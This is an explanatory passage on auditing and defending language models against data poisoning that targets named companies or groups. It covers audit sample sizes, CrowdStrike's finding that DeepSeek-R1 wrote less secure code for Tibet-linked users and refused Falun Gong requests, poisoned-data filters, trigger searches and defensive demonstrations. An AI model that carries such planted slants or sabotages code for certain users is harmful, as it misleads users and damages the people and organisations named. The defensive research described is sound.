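Answers vary by chance, so a small audit can easily miss a real change or find a false one. For a comparison between two models, a standard approximation gives the number of questions needed about each name:

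$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true shares of negative answers in the comparison model and the latest one. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ depends on the false alarm rate the auditor will accept, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of $z_{\beta}$ depends on how often the audit should detect a real change of this size, and is 0.84 for the common choice of 80%.

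Clean Alpaca criticised OpenAI in 6% of its answers, so a rise from 6% to 16% is a reasonable example:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.06 \times 0.94 + 0.16 \times 0.84)}{0.10^2} \approx 150$$

The auditor needs about 150 questions for each name on each model. Screening 1,000 names this way would produce about 50 false alarms even if none of them had changed. The Bonferroni correction reduces the false alarms by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of names, which leaves 0.005% for each. The critical value then rises from 1.96 to 4.06, and the number of questions rises to about 460.

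| Negative answers rise from 6% to | Questions for one name | Questions per name when screening 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 480 | 1,480 |
| 16% | 150 | 460 |
| 26% | 50 | 150 |

*Questions for each model, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise.*

Asking the two models 460 questions about each of 1,000 names requires 920,000 answers. The auditor can reduce this to roughly 440,000 by testing in two stages. The first stage uses 200 questions per name and accepts the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The second tests the 50 or so flagged names again, with about 400 new questions each and a Bonferroni correction for 50 names. Each stage detects a rise to 16% about 90% of the time, so both detect it about 81% of the time.

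These figures cover only the change between two models for one name. The change for other companies also varies by chance, so subtracting it requires more data. The auditor would need about 240 questions per name instead of 150 with one comparison company that stays at 6%, or about 170 with five.

The questions also need to differ. Thirty questions asked five times each give 150 answers, but repeated answers to the same question tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 150 answers contain only as much information as 50 independent ones.

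An audit of this size would easily have detected the poisoning in Alpaca, where the share of negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, because about ten questions would have been enough. It would almost certainly have missed the 2.6-point shift that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model after instruction tuning, which would take about 5,800 questions to detect.

### Why a difference is not proof of poisoning

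Quellmark might have recalled a faulty lock after the earlier version's training data ended. Accurate news reports would then make the latest version more critical of the company, and comparing Quellmark with other lock makers wouldn't reveal the reason, because only Quellmark had a recall. The comparison is more useful for ruling out general changes, such as a developer training the chatbot to be franker about all companies.

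The auditor can learn more by reading the negative answers. If most of them mention the recall, poisoning isn't needed to explain them. Repeated false claims that no reliable source has made are more suspicious, but models also make things up without being poisoned. Even if a false claim came from the training data, its author may not have intended to influence a model, as Waight and colleagues believe was the case with scripted Chinese news.

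Finding no difference is also inconclusive. The comparison model may have learned the same slant, or the audit may not measure the planted behaviour. An audit of tone would miss a model that describes a company favourably but writes insecure code for it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive groups

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, resembles a name-swap audit of code. It tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model to avoid any extra filters in DeepSeek's app.

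The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks, in areas such as databases and cryptography, and varied only the description of whom the code was for. A description could mention a financial institution or a healthcare provider, and could add that it was based in Tibet or run by Uyghurs. They tested 121 versions of the description and requested each task five times per version, which gave 30,250 answers. Another language model rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. A person also rated 85 of the answers, and judged against those ratings, the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

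R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added description, and 27.2% of the time when the code was described as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the description mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but gives no vulnerability rates for either. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a detailed answer, while Western models almost always agreed.

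The refusal rate is too high to be an accident, but the evidence on insecure code is weaker. Each description received 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap of at least 8.2 points about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons with the baseline. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the five answers to one task probably resemble each other and both sets of answers use the same tasks.

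CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The Tibet result also appears to be the largest it found, and the largest of many results usually overstates the real effect. That the researchers expected the affected groups to matter is only slightly reassuring, because six of the eight places, groups and disputes on their list are sensitive in China, so a chance result would probably have involved one of them too. An average over all the descriptions that mention Tibet would be more convincing than a single example.

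The investigation differs from a careful audit in two other ways. CrowdStrike doesn't say that it hid the names from the model that rated the code, and a program written for a Tibetan organisation may well contain the word "Tibet". The only uncontroversial location in the list was the United States, which is a poor match for Tibet because it appears in far more text about software. Mongolia would have been a better comparison. The list also included 13 named organisations, one of them CrowdStrike, but the published results don't include rates for them.

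CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. R1 could then have learned to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with negative qualities and begun to give worse answers when prompts mentioned them. This would be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the question.

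From the outside, this side effect would look just like a backdoor with a name trigger. An audit can therefore show that a model is unsafe for a particular organisation to use without showing that anyone attacked the model.

### Filtering data that mentions the name

A developer can also look for poison before training, and finding it then avoids the expense of retraining. If the poisoned examples name the target, a simple search can find them. After Yan and colleagues added 26 poisoned examples about Joe Biden to Alpaca's data, a search for his name would have returned only about 33 examples in all. A reviewer could read them in a few minutes, but would first have to think of searching for Biden.

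Automatic filters can remove poisoned examples even when the defender doesn't know which name the attacker chose. Xue and colleagues applied five filters together to 20 attacks on text classifiers, each with 50 poisoned examples that openly contained the trigger. Most triggers were names of people, fictional characters or organisations. Filtering reduced the attacks' success rates from at least 90% to between 0% and 48%, with a median of about 16%. Filters can stop many simple attacks, though this test favoured the defender because some filters used the victim model itself.

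The filters worked better against rarer triggers. The success rate of an attack using Pepe the King Prawn, a Muppets character, fell from over 99% to 0%, while that of one using Michael Jackson fell only from 94.3% to 42.1%. These two attacks used different models, but Xue and colleagues found the same pattern across their triggers. This gives little-known companies some protection, because 50 new examples about Quellmark would stand out more than 50 about Google.

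Draganov and colleagues tested this in *Insider Training* with two subjects, one much rarer than the other in ordinary data. Turkeys come up in 0.1% of Alpaca's examples and the United Kingdom in 2.2%. They poisoned 25% of a set of 500 prompts with requests that encouraged the model to discuss one of these subjects, then tried three filters.

The word-frequency filter looks for words that are unusually common compared with a trusted dataset. The semantic filter looks for examples whose meaning is closer to other examples in the suspect data than to anything in the trusted data. The model-based filter uses GPT-5-mini, a commercial model, to identify suspicious themes and then check each example for them. For comparison, the researchers removed 10% of the prompts at random.

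| Filter | Turkeys: poison caught | Turkeys: clean prompts removed | UK: poison caught | UK: clean prompts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7% | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| Model-based | 19% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| Word-frequency | 32% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| Semantic | 68% | 1% | 6% | 0% |

The semantic filter caught about 85 of the 125 poisoned prompts about turkeys but only seven or eight of those about the UK. The attack on turkeys was consistently weaker after filtering than after random removal, but the attack on the UK was not. These results fit the idea that poison about a common subject is harder to find, but two subjects are too few to prove it. The prompts may also have differed in other ways, such as how closely they resembled one another.

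The filters also wrongly flagged unfamiliar kinds of clean data. Draganov and colleagues set the word-frequency and semantic filters to each remove 10% of ordinary clean examples, then applied them to a clean dataset that developers use to teach models to refuse harmful requests. The word-frequency filter flagged 77.6% of that dataset, and the semantic filter flagged 13.6%. A developer who relied on the word-frequency filter could therefore delete most of their safety training data.

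Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when poison is rare. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 52,000 examples, of which 52 are poisoned. A filter that catches 68% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean examples would flag about 35 poisoned examples and 520 clean ones. A person could read all 555. In a pretraining set of a billion documents, the same filter would flag about 10 million clean ones, too many to check by hand.

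### Poison that leaves the name out

*Phantom Transfer* and other studies show that some poisoned examples never mention their target and pass data filters. Wallace and colleagues tested ways to find such examples among the film reviews they had poisoned.

Their first method used a small language model to rank about 7,000 full sentences by perplexity, since the hidden poison often reads oddly. On average, a reviewer who read the 622 most improbable sentences would find 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, compared with four or five if the sentences were chosen at random. The method did not find more partly because genuine film reviews also contain odd sentences.

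The second method works only if someone has noticed which phrase the model misjudges. The developer collects misclassified texts that contain the phrase, then ranks the training examples by how similar their internal representations in the model are to those of the collected texts. A reviewer reading in that order would find 42 of the 50 poisoned examples after 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the data. A name-swap audit could therefore help a developer find the poison by identifying the name to search for.

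Wallace and colleagues also suggest stopping training early. When the poison openly named the Bond film, the attack grew stronger gradually, while accuracy on ordinary reviews rose quickly and then levelled off. A shorter training run would weaken the attack, with some loss of accuracy. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's strength, so can't tell when to stop.

### Searching a finished model

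A company that adopts someone else's model usually can't see its training data. *ToxScreen* uses about 800 poisoned models to test what a defender can do without that data. The defender can examine the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model.

In the simplest and most successful search, the researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the tests measured how well a defender could recognise it, not how likely they would be to think of it. This limitation is serious for secret phrases but minor for company names, which a defender can easily list.

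Many other tokens also produced the planted behaviour. In one Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor for harmful requests, half of the other tokens made it comply at least 53% of the time. The poisoning had apparently weakened the model's safety training in general. *ToxScreen* treats this as a useful warning that something is wrong, even when the defender can't identify the trigger.

More sophisticated searches, which adjust the prompt step by step to produce the bad behaviour, never found the planted trigger, but they did find other strings that got past the model's safety training. Hughes and colleagues report recovering the trigger 42% of the time with a method that also measures how a token changes the model's reliance on the parameters behind refusal. Because that method was designed around refusals, the result is weak evidence that it would detect hostility to a named company.

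Entity steering, which made models hostile to Elon Musk, is the closest of these attacks to reputation poisoning. It worked in all six models, including two in which the researchers had little success planting a generally negative tone.

| Model | Negative answers about Musk | Negative answers after a trigger for general negativity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 85% |
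| OLMo-3-7B | 92% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 8% |

*Results for the strongest version of each attack.*

*ToxScreen* calls entity steering its stealthiest attack, because a search over tokens can't find it and the defender must already suspect the right person. That is true for a defender who searches blindly, but a tester who asked each of these models 20 questions about Musk and 20 about other business leaders would probably notice the difference, since more than half of the answers about Musk were negative. A weaker slant would be much harder to find.

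Standard benchmarks were less useful for detecting the poisoning. The poisoned models' average scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of those of clean models with the same training. Some scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points, and entity steering tended to raise them. A higher truthfulness score is unlikely to alarm most developers, and the defender in this scenario has no clean model for comparison.

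Spillover to other names can also reveal an attack. After researchers planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B using phrases about Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester could therefore have found this backdoor without testing phrases about Biden.

### Defensive demonstrations

A business that uses a model only through a web service can't inspect the model's parameters, but it can change the requests it sends. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, added several correctly answered examples to each request, hoping the model would follow them and ignore the trigger.

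They tested this on copies of Llama-2-7B trained on data with 10% poisoned examples. The models sorted film reviews, tweets or questions into categories. The most effective demonstrations gave five examples for each category, with a short explanation of each answer. These cut the attack success rate on film reviews from 99.1% to 10.3% when the triggers were rare tokens such as "cf", but only from 99.0% to 52.9% when the trigger was a sentence about watching a film. Accuracy on clean film reviews rose slightly, but it fell by about five points on tweets and seven on questions.

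Mo and colleagues also tried asking the model to check its own answer. In a poisoned Llama-3-8B, this reduced the success rate of rare-token triggers on film reviews from 99.7% to 23.4%. The model could evidently still judge the reviews correctly.

Virtual prompt injection, which slanted Alpaca's answers to open questions, is a harder case for both methods. Someone would have to write demonstrations that treat companies fairly, and people will disagree about what is fair. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable demonstrations are hard to choose for open-ended requests, and that including them makes every request longer and more expensive. A model that has learned a slanted opinion may also fail to flag it when asked to check its answer.

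Demonstrations might still help an auditor investigate a suspicious result. If the model stopped criticising Quellmark after the auditor added balanced answers about other lock makers to the prompt, that would at least show it can describe the company fairly. But balanced examples could also make a clean model less critical, so the auditor would have to run the same test on a clean model before suspecting poisoning.

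### What a company and a developer can each check

A company should start collecting chatbots' answers about itself before it suspects poisoning, because developers withdraw old models and an auditor can't question them afterwards. If Quellmark put the same 150 questions to each new version of the major chatbots and kept the answers, it would have a baseline for later comparisons. It could include questions about its subsidiaries and nicknames, and translate some questions into the languages its customers use.

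The company can also repeat the audit with web search on. If the criticism appears only then, it probably comes from a page the chatbot found, which the company can try to get corrected. If it appears with search off, training is a more likely source. The company can then send the developer its questions, the dated answers, and the results for other companies. These are much easier to investigate than a complaint about one bad answer.

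If the model is free to download, an outside expert can also measure how much probability it gives to sentences before and after swapping the company names. This can reveal a preference that rarely shows in written answers. The expert can compare the model with earlier published versions too, but can't see the training data unless the developer has released it.

Usually only the developer can trace a slant to its source. The developer can run the audit on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If the criticism first appears after instruction tuning, the developer can search the fine-tuning data for the company's name and check who supplied each example.

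The developer can then test whether the suspect examples caused the slant by training some copies of the model without them and other copies without the same number of randomly chosen examples. If the slant disappears only when the suspect examples are missing, they are very probably the cause. This test is affordable for fine-tuning, but repeating the pretraining of a large model would be extremely expensive. The developer could use smaller models instead, but given the conflicting results on model size, a large model may not behave the same way. To show that someone planted the examples deliberately, the developer would also need evidence about the people involved, such as payments to a supplier.
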